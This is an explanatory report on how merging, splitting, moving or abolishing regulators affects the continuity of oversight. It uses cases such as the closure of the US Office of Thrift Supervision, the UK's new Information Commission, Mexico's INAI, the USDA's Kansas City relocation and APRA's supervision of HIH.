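# How Reorganising Regulators Affects the Continuity of Technology Oversight

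## What an oversight regime is and how governments reorganise one

Technology oversight is the work of checking that firms that build or run a technology obey the law and do not endanger the public. Most industrial countries have long had public bodies that do this for telephone networks, nuclear reactors, aircraft and banks, and since 2023 several governments have set up institutes that test advanced AI models. Governments often merge, split, rename or close these bodies, or move them between ministries, while the reactors and phone networks keep running. How much of the oversight survives a reorganisation depends on what it consisted of before.

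An oversight regime is everything a government uses to supervise one technology or industry. It has five parts: laws, an agency, staff, information and open cases. The laws set out what firms must do and what officials may demand of them, and the agency holds those powers. Its staff know the industry, and some of what they know may not be written down. Its information includes licence files, inspection reports and data that firms supplied. The open cases are the investigations, licence applications and lawsuits in progress. Reorganisation changes the agency, but the other four parts depend on it. The law typically names the agency as the body that may impose a fine, and the agency employs the staff, received the firms' data in confidence and is the party to the lawsuits. Continuity is the degree to which powers, expertise, enforcement and independence survive the change.

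### The kinds of reorganisation

A reorganisation changes which body holds an oversight task, or where that body sits in government. There are six main kinds.

- A merger joins two or more bodies into one. The UK formed Ofcom, its communications regulator, by merging older regulators.
- A split divides one body's work among several. In 1989 the US abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated savings-and-loan banks, and, as Carpenter and Lewis (2004) recount in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, parcelled out its duties to two new agencies and a restructured third.
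- A mandate transfer passes an oversight task from one body to another. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board, an example from the political scientist David Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*.
- A relocation puts an existing body under a different parent department. The UK moved oversight of its Government Car and Despatch Agency from the Cabinet Office to the Department for Transport.
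- A renaming changes the title and sometimes the emphasis. The Dutch government renamed its Air Traffic Security body Air Traffic Control Netherlands from 1998, which Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Organizational Demography*, read as a sign of a more international role.
- An abolition closes a body and ends most of its work. In 1995 Congress eliminated the US Bureau of Mines together with its staff and most of its functions.

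Actual cases rarely fit one line of that list. The 1989 reform was an abolition, a split and a mandate transfer at once.

Budget cuts and changes of leadership differ from reorganisation because the body keeps its task and only its funding or director changes. But a funding decision can also abolish a body. When the new Republican majority refused the Bureau of Mines an appropriation, the bureau closed within three months, with the loss of more than 1,200 jobs.

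Some governments can reorganise more easily than others. The Institute for Government's *Machinery of government changes* explains that a British prime minister can create or abolish departments without first asking Parliament, and the legal order that follows usually takes effect unless MPs object. In the US, creating or abolishing a department requires a statute. As a result, according to *Reorganising central government* (2010) by the National Audit Office, which audits UK public spending for Parliament, the UK had created 25 departments since 1980, of which 13 no longer existed, while the US had created two and kept both. American presidents had more freedom to reorganise below the level of departments. Between 1932 and 1984 they sent Congress more than 100 reorganisation plans, one of which created the Environmental Protection Agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's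 *Presidential Reorganization Authority*. Their authority to submit such plans expired at the end of 1984.

In some policy areas, governments reorganise the same task repeatedly within a few years, which is called churn. Britain's Department of Trade and Industry lasted 24 years, until 2007, but two departments created that year each lasted less than two years. The technology department that Britain created in 2023 lasted until 2026, and the Institute for Government expected the change to bring uncertainty and a loss of focus.

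### Why governments reorganise

Reorganisation often follows a scandal or a failure. The savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s led to the abolition of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board. But a failure seldom determines what should come next. When Congress investigated lending by the federal Reconstruction Finance Corporation in 1950 and 1951, both parties agreed that something was wrong, but Democrats mainly wanted to put the corporation under a single administrator and Republicans wanted to abolish it. Lewis uses the episode to argue that judgements of agency failure depend heavily on party.

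Saving money is the justification that politicians offer most. Carpenter and Lewis write that almost all efforts to terminate agencies come with a promise of lower costs, but the savings rarely follow because somebody else usually takes over the tasks. Closing a body also costs money up front. The National Audit Office put the gross cost of 51 British reorganisations between 2005 and 2009 at £780 million, about £15 million each, and thought this an underestimate because it left out things like lost expertise. One finance director told the auditors that "it was never made clear what the intended benefits were". Carpenter and Lewis found fewer closures when the US deficit was high, the opposite of what one might expect if savings were the real motive. Of the later studies from elsewhere that Kuipers and colleagues reviewed, some found that budget pressure raises the risk of closure and others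 found no effect.

A third motive is coordination. In 2008 the UK moved energy policy and climate policy from separate ministries into one Department of Energy and Climate Change, and nobody expected the change to save money. Improvements in coordination are hard to measure and slow to arrive. A senior official involved in a 2016 British merger told the Institute for Government that the new department took around two years to work as a single entity.

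Another motive is political control, which some governments state openly. According to the National Audit Office's *Reorganising central government bodies* (2012), the UK cut back its public bodies after 2010 mainly to make their work more accountable to elected politicians, by moving it into departments or out to local government. Savings were a secondary aim. Other governments give a different reason. Republican leaders presented the 1995 closure of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on the effects of new technology, as a cut to Congress's own budget, but many Republicans resented its expansion into subjects such as health care. James, Petrovsky and colleagues tested for the political motive across British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012. They found that ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially when the press was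 paying attention, and that agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to be closed than the rest. Spectacular failures do occasionally bring agencies down, but these findings suggest that ordinary poor performance explains few closures, and that the stated reason for a reorganisation is weak evidence of the real one.

### What can break

Legal powers can lapse if the new body's statute does not carry over the old body's rules, orders and licences. The regulator can lose expertise when experienced staff leave. Enforcement can stall because investigators spend a year on office moves and new reporting lines, or because nobody is sure who is responsible for a case. A regulator can also become less independent when it moves closer to a minister or an industry.

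The last danger is usually called regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees at the public's expense. The idea goes back to 1971, when the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that as a rule an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Firms lack the state's power to coerce, and Stigler listed four uses of that power that an industry will seek: subsidies, barriers against new rivals, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, kept out new rivals for decades. By 1971 it had not let a new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938.

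Stigler also ran a test using the limits that American states put on truck weights in the early 1930s. Trucks were then taking short-haul freight from the railways, so railways had most to gain from strict limits in states where their own hauls were short. Limits were stricter in those states, and looser where farmers owned many trucks or the roads were good. This evidence is only suggestive, because good roads are a public-interest reason to allow heavier trucks, and only the railway result bears directly on the power of a regulated industry's rivals.

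Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". On Stigler's account, the industry usually gets the regulation it wants from the start, whereas people who speak of capture today often mean that a sound regulator has become lenient over time. Reorganisation might cure this leniency by breaking up cosy relationships with the industry, but it does much less if the industry also has a say in the design of the replacement.

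### How often agencies end

For a long time political scientists assumed that government agencies hardly ever die. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) seemed to bear them out. Kaufman compared the US federal bodies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, and found that 27 of the 1923 bodies, or 15%, had disappeared. (Lewis sets the same 27 deaths against 421 agencies, the whole sample from both dates, which makes 6%.)

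Lewis traced 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by the close of that period. That is 59%, although the figure in the article is 62%.

Much of the difference between Kaufman's and Lewis's results comes from which agencies they counted. An agency created in 1935 and closed in 1950 appears in neither of Kaufman's two snapshots, so his method misses such short-lived bodies. Kaufman also looked only at executive departments, which house many of the state's oldest functions, and admitted that this selection leaned heavily towards continuity. Lewis followed every agency on his list from its creation.

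Kaufman and Lewis also defined the death of an organisation differently. Kaufman counted an organisation as dead only when the boundaries around its group of people had vanished. Lewis left out agencies that merely changed their name or moved whole into a larger body, but counted an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions all changed, even if staff and some of the work carried on. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, suspected that this raised Lewis's figure. For example, in 1949 the US moved the National Archives into another agency, with a new name and some new duties. Lewis treated the result as a new agency, but Boin and colleagues did not, because the leader, building and staff were the same. Even by Boin and colleagues' rules, only 16 of 63 bodies from Franklin Roosevelt's first term still existed in 2007.

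Across eleven studies from several countries, Kuipers and colleagues found that an average of 54% of public bodies ended, or about 1.5% a year. Annual rates ranged from 0.4% to 3.1%, with the highest among British executive agencies. Kaufman found that 15% of the bodies he studied ended over fifty years, or 0.3% a year.

Carpenter and Lewis estimated that an agency's risk of termination peaks about five years after its creation. They argued that politicians wait until they have seen enough of an agency to judge it, because closing one is costly and hard to undo. Lewis found that an agency's yearly risk of termination rises by about 67% when the president is from a different party than the one in office at its creation, and that agencies created by statute run about half the risk of those created by executive action. Whether independence protects an agency is less clear. New Deal agencies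 outside any existing department were at higher risk than the others for roughly the first five and a half years, and at lower risk after that.

Congress rarely gives up a function once it has taken it on, as Lewis stresses, and "terminated" agencies usually pass their work to another body. Termination rates therefore largely measure how often mandates are transferred, and any damage happens during the handover. None of these figures measures how often oversight itself ends.

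### Measuring the effect

When a reorganisation follows a failure, comparing the years before and after is a misleading way to judge whether it did harm. Carpenter and Lewis observe that agencies seldom make the news, and usually for something bad, so the "before" figure often comes from an agency's worst year. Bad years are partly bad luck, so some of the recovery credited to the reform would have happened anyway. Other changes happen at the same time, such as Parliament voting more money or frightened firms fixing problems at their own plants. The count of breaches can also change, since a more vigorous inspector finds more of them and makes a safer industry look worse.

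Often there are no baseline data from before a reorganisation. None of the departments that the National Audit Office surveyed had set measures to track the benefits of their reorganisation, although the auditors had recommended collecting baseline data in their 2006 report on the Ofcom merger. James and colleagues, who did have performance data, found that replacement agencies in Britain performed no better than the ones they replaced.

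Economists' standard response is a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in the group that the reorganisation affected and subtracts the change over the same period in a group that it left alone:

Effect = (R₁ − R₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

Here R is the average outcome in the reorganised group, C is the average in the comparison group, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after.

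An invented country has one inspectorate for chemical plants in the north and another in the south. After a bad year in the north, the government merges the northern inspectorate into a large ministry and leaves the southern one unchanged. Serious accidents in the north fall from 40 a year to 34, and the minister calls the merger a success. In the south they fall from 30 to 20. The merger's estimated effect is the change in the north minus the change in the south, or (34 − 40) − (20 − 30) = 4. If accidents in the north had also fallen by 10, there would have been 30, so the merger appears to have caused four extra accidents a year.

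The comparison depends on the condition "had the north improved as much as the south". This is the parallel-trends assumption: without the reorganisation, both groups would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers check whether the two groups moved together in the years before. If they did, that supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. The choice of scale also matters. If the south's improvement is measured as a fall of one third instead of a fall of ten, the north should have reached about 27, and the merger looks worse.

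This assumption can also break down when a reform follows a failure. Suppose the north normally had 32 accidents a year and the 40 was unusually high. Accidents there would have fallen by about eight anyway, on top of the fall of ten that both regions shared, so the merger would have caused nearer twelve extra accidents than four. Averaging several earlier years helps, as does using a comparison group that also had a bad year. The reform must also leave the comparison group unaffected, which it doesn't if the ministry borrows southern inspectors to fill gaps in the north. Bank supervision has given economists some of the better opportunities to use this method, because banks with different supervisors operate in the same markets.

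## How legal powers and open cases pass to a new body

In 2010, Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which supervised savings-and-loan banks, known in America as thrifts. The OTS was one of the agencies that had replaced the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in 1989. It was closed partly because of a belief that its lax supervision had contributed to the failures of Washington Mutual and IndyMac. The closure moved about 10% of American deposit-taking institutions to new supervisors (Granja and Leuz, *The Death of a Regulator*, 2022).

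### The transfer, step by step

Title III of the Dodd-Frank Act, the law that closed the OTS, set one date for the agency to lose its powers and a later date for it to be abolished. President Obama signed the Act on 21 July 2010, and the powers moved a year later, on the "transfer date". The Treasury Secretary could have delayed that date by up to six months, but had to publish any new date within 270 days of the Act's passage. The OTS and its successors issued a joint implementation plan in January 2011.

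The OTS was abolished on 19 October 2011, 90 days after the transfer date. During those 90 days it supervised no institutions, and its head had authority only to wind up its affairs, such as managing the staff and property that had not yet moved. Its successors therefore already held its powers when it was abolished.

Dodd-Frank's transfer provisions, now in the US Code under *Powers and duties transferred*, divided the work mainly by type of institution. A separate part of the law covered consumer protection.

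| Successor | What it received from the OTS |
|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Board | Supervision of thrifts' parent companies and their non-bank subsidiaries, and the power to make rules for them; rules on thrifts' dealings with affiliates, loans to insiders, and tying (making one product conditional on buying another) |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | Supervision of federally chartered thrifts; most other rule-making for all thrifts |
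| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Supervision of state-chartered thrifts |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Consumer protection powers |

The FDIC examined state-chartered thrifts, but the OCC inherited the power to write most of the rules for them, so these thrifts had to deal with several federal authorities on matters that the OTS had handled alone.

For each function it took over, a successor agency received whatever powers the OTS had held on the day before the transfer date, so Congress did not have to list each power and risk leaving one out. Other federal statutes still mentioned the OTS. Under the US Code's *References in Federal law to Federal banking agencies*, those mentions refer, from the transfer date, to whichever agency inherited the function.

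### What a savings clause preserves

Transferring a power to a new body does not settle what happens to actions the old body has already taken under it. Suppose that in May 2011 the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had ordered a thrift to raise more capital by December. By August the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervised the thrift, but it had not issued the order. The thrift's lawyers could argue that the order bound their client only to the OTS, which no longer had authority over it, and the OCC might have to examine the thrift again and open a new case. A savings clause prevents that argument by keeping existing rules, orders and cases in force.

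The savings clause in Dodd-Frank kept the OTS's orders, agreements, regulations and even its informal guidance in effect on their existing terms until a successor or a court changed them. The OCC could therefore enforce an old OTS order against a thrift, and a thrift could hold the OCC to an agreement it had reached with the OTS. Existing rights and debts also survived, so a thrift that owed a fine still owed it. Lawsuits continued, with the agency that had inherited the relevant function taking the OTS's place in court.

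Without the statute, a lawsuit might "abate" (the statute's term) under an old common law rule that could end a case when one of the parties ceased to exist. The claimant then had to start again, perhaps after the time limit for suing had passed.

When a legislature omits a savings clause, general law fills part of the gap. A general American statute preserves penalties incurred under a law before Congress repealed it, and Britain's Interpretation Act 1978 similarly protects rights, liabilities, investigations and legal proceedings. But a surviving liability is of little use if nobody can tell which official may now collect the fine or defend the appeal. A badly drafted transfer is therefore more likely to cause litigation and delay than to immediately erase a regulator's past work.

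Firms also need to know which old rules still apply and whom to ask about them. Congress required the successors to identify the continuing regulations by the transfer date, and the OCC and FDIC did so in a joint notice, *Dodd–Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act*. In the weeks after the transfer, each successor republished thrift rules under its own name, but Granja and Leuz found that the new supervisors enforced the rules more strictly.

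A savings clause does little for work that has not yet produced a legal result, such as a half-finished examination. The examiners who began it may be the only people who know why a particular loan file worried them. Congress therefore protected the staff as well. Title III sent OTS employees to the OCC and the FDIC, and the heads of the three agencies had to agree how many people the work required. For 30 months after the transfer date, the new employers could not dismiss these employees without cause, cut their basic pay or move them to another part of the country against their will. Examiners could still resign.

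### Britain's Information Commission

The UK recently replaced a regulator without dividing its work. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforced data protection and freedom of information law. It was legally a corporation sole, meaning that one office-holder, the commissioner, was the regulator and held all its powers. Parliament decided to replace the commissioner with an Information Commission that has a board, as Ofcom does.

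Part 6 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* creates the Commission, abolishes the commissioner's office and transfers its functions. Any mention of the commissioner in a law or document is to be treated as a mention of the Commission. Parliament left much of the rest to the Secretary of State, who may make a scheme that moves property, liabilities and employment contracts. The scheme may also allow court cases and other unfinished business to continue. Congress instead wrote its savings clause into Dodd-Frank itself, so thrifts could read it a year before the transfer. The British approach makes mistakes easier to correct, but people with open cases have to wait for the scheme to learn exactly how it treats them.

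The general rule about mentions of the commissioner applies only "so far as is appropriate", which leaves room for dispute, so the government also amended individual laws. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision) Regulations* (2026) replace "Commissioner" with "Commission" in laws dating back to the Registration Service Act 1953, and change "he" to "it" in the Consumer Credit Act 1974. They also preserve the pension arrangements of the serving commissioner, John Edwards, for his term as first chair of the new body. Ministers timed the amendments to take effect with the transfer so that the law would never refer to a regulator without powers.

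The preparations took longer than the government had planned. In its *Data Use and Access Act 2025 plans for commencement*, it expected the change in early 2026. Edwards became chair of the Commission on 20 August 2025, but the new body did not yet have any functions. According to Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision) Regulations* (2026), the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones asked in March 2026 for a firm date and an assurance that enforcement would not dip. Lord Leong, for the government, could say only that it would be "later in spring", because ministers had not finished appointing the board. On enforcement, he said the technology department was working with the ICO on a smooth transfer.

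John Edwards resigned as information commissioner on 19 June after an investigation into his conduct found a case to answer (Civil Service World, *John Edwards resigns as information commissioner after investigation finds 'case to answer'*, 2026). In July the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which sponsored the ICO. Privacy Laws & Business reported in *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* that nobody yet knew which department would sponsor the regulator next.

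The Information Commission took over from the ICO on 30 September 2026, with an interim chief executive, seven non-executive members and no permanent chair. Its role, responsibilities and powers were the same as the ICO's, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). Part 6 of the Act does not pause any complaint or extend any deadline. The functions passed on a single day, so there was no gap in legal authority, although the ICO had worked for more than thirteen months knowing that it was about to be replaced.

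The episode gave some support to each side in the argument over the board. Ministers had said that a board would make the regulator more resilient, and Edwards's resignation showed how much a corporation sole depends on one person. Clement-Jones had objected that ministers would gain influence over the regulator by choosing most of the board, and the Commission could not start work until ministers had filled enough of its seats.

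A planned review of the ICO's culture also moved between departments. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, announced it in July, but it started only on 26 November, under the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, whose department had become the Information Commission's sponsor (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched*, 2026).

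### Mexico's INAI

Mexico closed its data protection authority, INAI, in March 2025 and paused most of its casework during the handover. INAI enforced data protection law against companies and public bodies, and heard appeals from people whose information requests the federal government had refused. Because the constitution made INAI autonomous, abolishing it required a constitutional amendment, which Congress passed in late 2024. The amendment also abolished several other autonomous bodies, including the telecoms regulator. The laws implementing the change for INAI came into force on 21 March 2025.

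INAI's data protection powers went to the Anti-Corruption and Good Governance Secretariat, a ministry under the president. Appeals over federal information went to Transparencia para el Pueblo ("Transparency for the People"), a new body attached to the same ministry. The successors had to decide pending cases under the rules in force when each case began. However, the new legislation suspended procedures and appeals for 90 calendar days, until the middle of June. During that time, public bodies still had to accept and answer requests for information, but a person whose request they refused could not get a ruling on the refusal.

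On paper, the savings provisions worked and nobody lost a case because INAI had closed, although complainants had to wait three more months. For many of them the delay was only an annoyance, but a journalist who wanted a contract before a vote, or a patient who wanted a clinic to stop sharing medical records, could not make up the lost time.

The British government kept the old regulator running until the new one was ready, while Mexico closed INAI first and then gave its successors time to organise. The British order is better for anyone with an open complaint, even if it prolongs uncertainty for staff. Mexico also put a ministry in charge of checking how the rest of the government handles personal data, and preserving the old cases could not make up for that loss of independence.

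### Moving a minister's functions

Transferring the ICO's powers required an Act of Parliament because earlier Acts had given them to the commissioner by name. Moving ministers' functions can be much simpler. On 3 June 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, moved government cyber security from the Cabinet Office to DSIT with immediate effect through a short written statement, *Machinery of Government* (Starmer, 2025). Another statement that October, *Machinery of Government* (UK Parliament, 2025), gave the Cabinet Office overall responsibility for the new digital identity scheme, also with immediate effect.

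A prime minister can often move work from one secretary of state to another without amending a statute, because most British statutes give powers to "the Secretary of State" without specifying which one. In law the secretaries of state share a single office, so any of them may use such a power. But the government needs a transfer of functions order under the Ministers of the Crown Act 1975 to move functions that the law gives to a particular minister, or property and contracts that a department holds in its own minister's name.

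The monarch makes the order on ministers' advice. The order can transfer property and liabilities, change references in older Acts, and let the new minister finish what the previous one began, including court cases. It protects ministers' unfinished work as a savings clause protects a regulator's. The order usually comes some time after the announcement. Rishi Sunak created DSIT in February 2023, and the order making the related legal changes took effect in May.

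An order of this kind moves only ministers' functions, so a prime minister could not have used one to take the ICO's powers. But a prime minister can change which minister sponsors a regulator, as happened to the ICO during its own transfer.

Because moves are so easy, they can also happen repeatedly. In 2024 the government transferred the Government Digital Service from the Cabinet Office to DSIT, as BCS notes in *All change in government departments for the tech sector*. In July 2026 the service moved again, to the culture department, its third home in about two years. Policy on digital identity left the Cabinet Office in the same reshuffle, nine months after Starmer had put it there, according to the government's fact sheet on the changes. Organising a move also takes longer than announcing it. In early August a parliamentary committee was still asking ministers to confirm their plans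 for science, and its members warned that vital issues were being missed, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026).

### Bodies that have no statute

Many public bodies that deal with technology, including advisory committees, research units inside ministries and the AI institutes, have no statutory basis. A minister can move such a body quickly because it has no legal powers to transfer. But much of its usefulness depends on other people's consent, which a savings clause does not preserve because it covers only legal rights and duties.

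An AI developer that lets a government team test its models before release has usually agreed to do so voluntarily and can withdraw. If the team moves to another ministry, a savings clause could preserve the access agreement on its existing terms, but the developer would still be free to withdraw. By contrast, when the Office of Thrift Supervision closed, the thrifts transferred to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency could not refuse to let it examine their books.

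Parts of an access agreement may be binding, such as a contract that protects the developer's trade secrets. The team is seldom a legal person, so the contracting party is normally the ministry or its minister. A transfer order can move the contract to the new ministry, but if the contract limits who may see the material, the new ministry's officials may still need the developer's permission.

The government grants a security clearance to a named person, and an employer has to sponsor it. When cleared staff move to a new ministry, the ministry must take over each sponsorship. It also needs offices and computer systems that the security authorities have approved for secret material. Until it has them, cleared staff may be unable to open their own files. In July 2026 the British government moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office and, in the same set of changes, put the security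 vetting service into a new agency.

Memoranda of understanding are another weak point. Public bodies use them to agree how they will share data or work together, often with counterparts abroad, and most expressly create no legal obligations. A partner may be happy to continue, but it may also want to know who now has access to its data and whether the new ministry has other uses for them. Sometimes the partner is allowed to share information only with a body that the law names, so the law has to be changed first. Even a willing partner has to find time to sign again, and one that had already lost interest may not reply.

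## How reorganisation drains expertise

Congress could protect the thrift examiners from dismissal, but it could not stop them from resigning, and a savings clause cannot preserve the expertise lost when examiners leave.

When an agency is reorganised, its loss of expertise tends to follow a sequence that begins with uncertainty among staff. They hear of a planned merger, move or closure long before they learn where they will work, for whom and at what grade. *Legacies of the past* (Kleizen, 2020), a doctoral thesis on reorganised public bodies, cites earlier research that listed 21 sources of uncertainty during a restructuring, including layoffs, career prospects and changes in an organisation's culture. A relocation forces a more direct choice, because each employee must move house or leave by a set date.

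Then people start to leave, and those with the best outside offers tend to leave first. Suppose examiners stay as long as the job is worth more to them than their best alternative. Uncertainty makes the job worth less to everybody, so the first to leave are those whose alternatives were already nearly as good. Public pay scales add to the problem because they pay two examiners of the same grade about the same, although a bank might offer one of them twice as much as the other. An agency that loses a fifth of its staff this way may lose much more than a fifth of its ability. Relocations are less selective, because they also push out people with a working spouse or children at school, however good they are at the job.

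Staff who leave take tacit knowledge with them, the know-how that files do not record. An insurance supervisor's files hold the returns that each company sent in, but an experienced supervisor also knows that one company always reports its large claims late, and that an alarming ratio at another is an accounting quirk. Nobody writes this down because nobody needs to until the supervisor resigns. A newcomer mostly learns it by working beside the person who has it, which is impossible if that person left before the newcomer started.

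Replacing staff who leave is slow. The agency has to advertise, vet and train while its future looks doubtful to applicants, and the people who would have done the training have often left.

### An agency of 100 examiners

An invented agency employs 100 examiners. In an ordinary year eight of them resign on the last day, and eight recruits start the next morning. A recruit does a quarter of an experienced examiner's work in the first year, half in the second, three quarters in the third and all of it from then on. For simplicity, only fully trained examiners resign. The agency then always has 76 fully trained examiners and eight recruits in each of the three training years, which gives an effective capacity of

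76 + 8 × (0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75) = 88

experienced examiners. In Year 0 the government announces a merger, and 32 examiners resign at the end of the year instead of eight. After that, resignations go back to normal. The table follows the agency in two cases: one where it fills every vacancy immediately, and one where it can recruit at most 16 people a year.

| Year | Staff (immediate hiring) | Effective capacity | Staff (at most 16 recruits a year) | Effective capacity |
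|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 88 | 100 | 88 |
| 1 | 100 | 70 | 84 | 66 |
| 2 | 100 | 76 | 92 | 70 |
| 3 | 100 | 82 | 100 | 76 |
| 4 | 100 | 88 | 100 | 82 |
| 5 | 100 | 88 | 100 | 86 |
| 6 | 100 | 88 | 100 | 88 |

With immediate hiring, the agency in Year 1 has 52 fully trained examiners, 32 new recruits, and eight people in each of the second and third years of training, so its capacity is 52 + 8 + 4 + 6 = 70. It loses 36 examiner-years of work before it recovers, even though every post stays filled. With slower hiring it loses 60 examiner-years. A minister could then truthfully announce in Year 3 that every post was filled, but the agency's capacity would not recover until Year 6.

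The example leaves out the time experienced staff spend teaching recruits. If each first-year recruit also takes up a quarter of an experienced colleague's time, the shortfall in Year 1 grows from 18 examiners to 24. Some turnover is good for an organisation, however. *Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019), a panel study of 30 divisions of a single agency, found that performance on highly standardised tasks rose with turnover up to a point and fell beyond it. Such tasks include checking that a form is complete, but judging whether an insurer has set aside enough money for future claims is much less standardised.

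### The move to Kansas City

The best-documented loss of staff from a relocation happened at two research agencies of the US Department of Agriculture. The Economic Research Service studies farming and food, and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture funds agricultural science. Neither is a regulator, so their experience shows how a move affects specialist staff but not how it affects regulated firms.

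The department announced in August 2018 that it wanted to move both agencies out of Washington. By October it had 136 proposals from 35 states, and on 13 June 2019 it chose the Kansas City region, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). The move took place that September, about three months after employees learned the destination.

Both agencies lost more than half their staff, according to Government Accountability Office (GAO) findings reported by Government Executive (2023). GAO audits federal bodies for Congress. The department's economic analysis of possible sites left out the cost of staff leaving and of interrupted work, according to GAO's *Evidence-Based Policy Making* (2022). President Trump's chief of staff, Mick Mulvaney, joked that the move was "a wonderful way to streamline government" (KSTP, *USDA relocations curtail ag research, farmer confidence*).

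Tom Bewick, a programme leader at the food and agriculture institute who agreed to move, said in Illinois Public Media's *Critics Of Relocating USDA Research Agencies Point To Brain Drain* that the remaining staff were working "double duty, triple duty". The department offered recent retirees half their old salary to come back as temporary workers, which suggests that managers knew how much knowledge was missing from the files. Senator Roy Blunt of Missouri thought Kansas City's resources more than made up for a short-term loss of people who were "well along in their career anyway", but those people have the most tacit knowledge.

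The Economic Research Service produced fewer key reports as its staff left in fiscal years 2019 and 2020, GAO's *Agency Relocations* (2022) found. In early 2021 the two agencies still had 235 vacancies between them. By May 2022 they had hired about 450 people and employed about 650, according to Federal News Network, so if all the recruits stayed, roughly seven in ten employees had arrived since the move. Agri-Pulse's *USDA needs to plan better for agency relocations, GAO says* reported GAO's judgment that workforce size and productivity "had largely recovered" within two years, but that most staff were new and knew the agencies less well than their predecessors. GAO also found that the share of Black employees at one of the agencies fell from 47% to 19%.

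Productivity recovered faster than the worked example would predict for agencies with so many newcomers. One reason may be that some recruits arrived already trained, since agricultural economists can learn their work at a university, while examiners of savings banks mostly learn on the job. The department also eased the move by using special authority to hire people directly, letting some of them work outside Kansas City and allowing others to telework, according to Federal News Network's *USDA has recovered from attrition, but new research staff is less diverse*. Counting reports can also overstate the recovery, because it doesn't measure their quality.

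Regulators can suffer the same losses. An American savings-bank supervisor lost most of its examiners when it moved from Little Rock to Dallas in the 1980s. In Australia, a regulator lost experienced staff in the years before an insurer it supervised collapsed.

### Australia's APRA and the collapse of HIH

In 1998, following an inquiry led by the businessman Stan Wallis, the Australian government created the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA). Prudential regulation means checking that banks, insurers and pension funds will be able to pay what they owe. APRA took over this work from eleven bodies, including the Reserve Bank and the Insurance and Superannuation Commission, a specialist regulator headquartered in Canberra. APRA's head office was in Sydney.

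APRA spent most of its first year on an office move, new employment terms and new internal processes, according to *Australian Prudential Regulation Authority* (2005), a teaching case from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government. APRA's chief executive, Graeme Thompson, admitted in its first annual report that the transition had been hard on people whose jobs moved from Canberra to Sydney and on those who had enjoyed long, stable careers with their old employer.

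When the government abolished the insurance commission, it shed most of the commission's enforcement staff, according to the Australian Financial Review's *Why this was Australia's most significant corporate collapse* (2022). One employee who lost a job there complained to the trade press that hardly anyone remained who understood general insurance, meaning insurance other than life cover. APRA's eleven predecessors had employed about 550 people on prudential supervision and supporting office functions. By early 2001 APRA had fewer than 400, and Super Review (2004) reported that basing it in Sydney had made it harder to attract and keep supervisors.

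Part of that fall was deliberate. The government expected a merged regulator to need fewer people, particularly in support functions, so the total overstates the loss of supervisors. But John Laker, APRA's chairman after the collapse, acknowledged that it had also lost experienced front-line supervisors and risk specialists because of the merger. "We just did not have enough staff," he said, according to Super Review (2005).

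HIH had been Australia's second-largest insurance company. Soon after APRA opened, it approved HIH's takeover of a rival insurer, FAI. The World Socialist Web Site (2003), a partisan outlet, reported evidence given to a public inquiry about APRA's supervision of the enlarged group. New staff received a one-page summary of each company they supervised and about six days' training. APRA planned to assign seven officers to HIH but started with three, and by late 2000 it had one or two. Meanwhile, APRA received warnings about HIH, some from actuaries inside the group.

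HIH's position worsened quickly in 2000. It put several business lines into a joint venture with the German insurer Allianz, and its share price dropped sharply. The next month it stopped selling new policies in the United States. Then its banker, Westpac, asked for an audit, and the auditors called HIH's finances "delicately poised", according to the Australian Treasury's *The rise and fall of HIH Insurance Group*. HIH failed to file its return to APRA for the last quarter of the year. Its main companies went into provisional liquidation on 15 March 2001. The research note *Report of the Royal Commission into HIH Insurance* (2003) called this probably the largest corporate failure in Australia up to that time. The debts came to A$5.3 billion.

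John Palmer, a Canadian regulator, reviewed APRA's role in the collapse of HIH. He found that the officers responsible for HIH knew little about general insurance and were overwhelmed by its problems, because they had "neither the manpower nor the expertise" to cope. The article *Palmer report outlines APRA’s role in HIH’s demise* also reports a finding in APRA's favour, that it had inherited an Insurance Act years behind international practice.

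The government also set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to summon witnesses, under the judge Neville Owen. Its senior counsel, Wayne Martin, was harsher than Palmer. According to Insurance Times, Martin said that APRA had missed at least 17 opportunities in the two years before the collapse, had discouraged another government agency from sending in an inspector, and might as well not have existed. Owen's report of April 2003 described HIH's decline as "a shambling journey towards oblivion" and blamed it mainly on the company's mismanagement, according to Insurance Journal's *HIH Report Cites Mismanagement as Cause of Collapse* (2003). Owen criticised the regulators for acting late, but concluded that APRA could not have prevented the failure.

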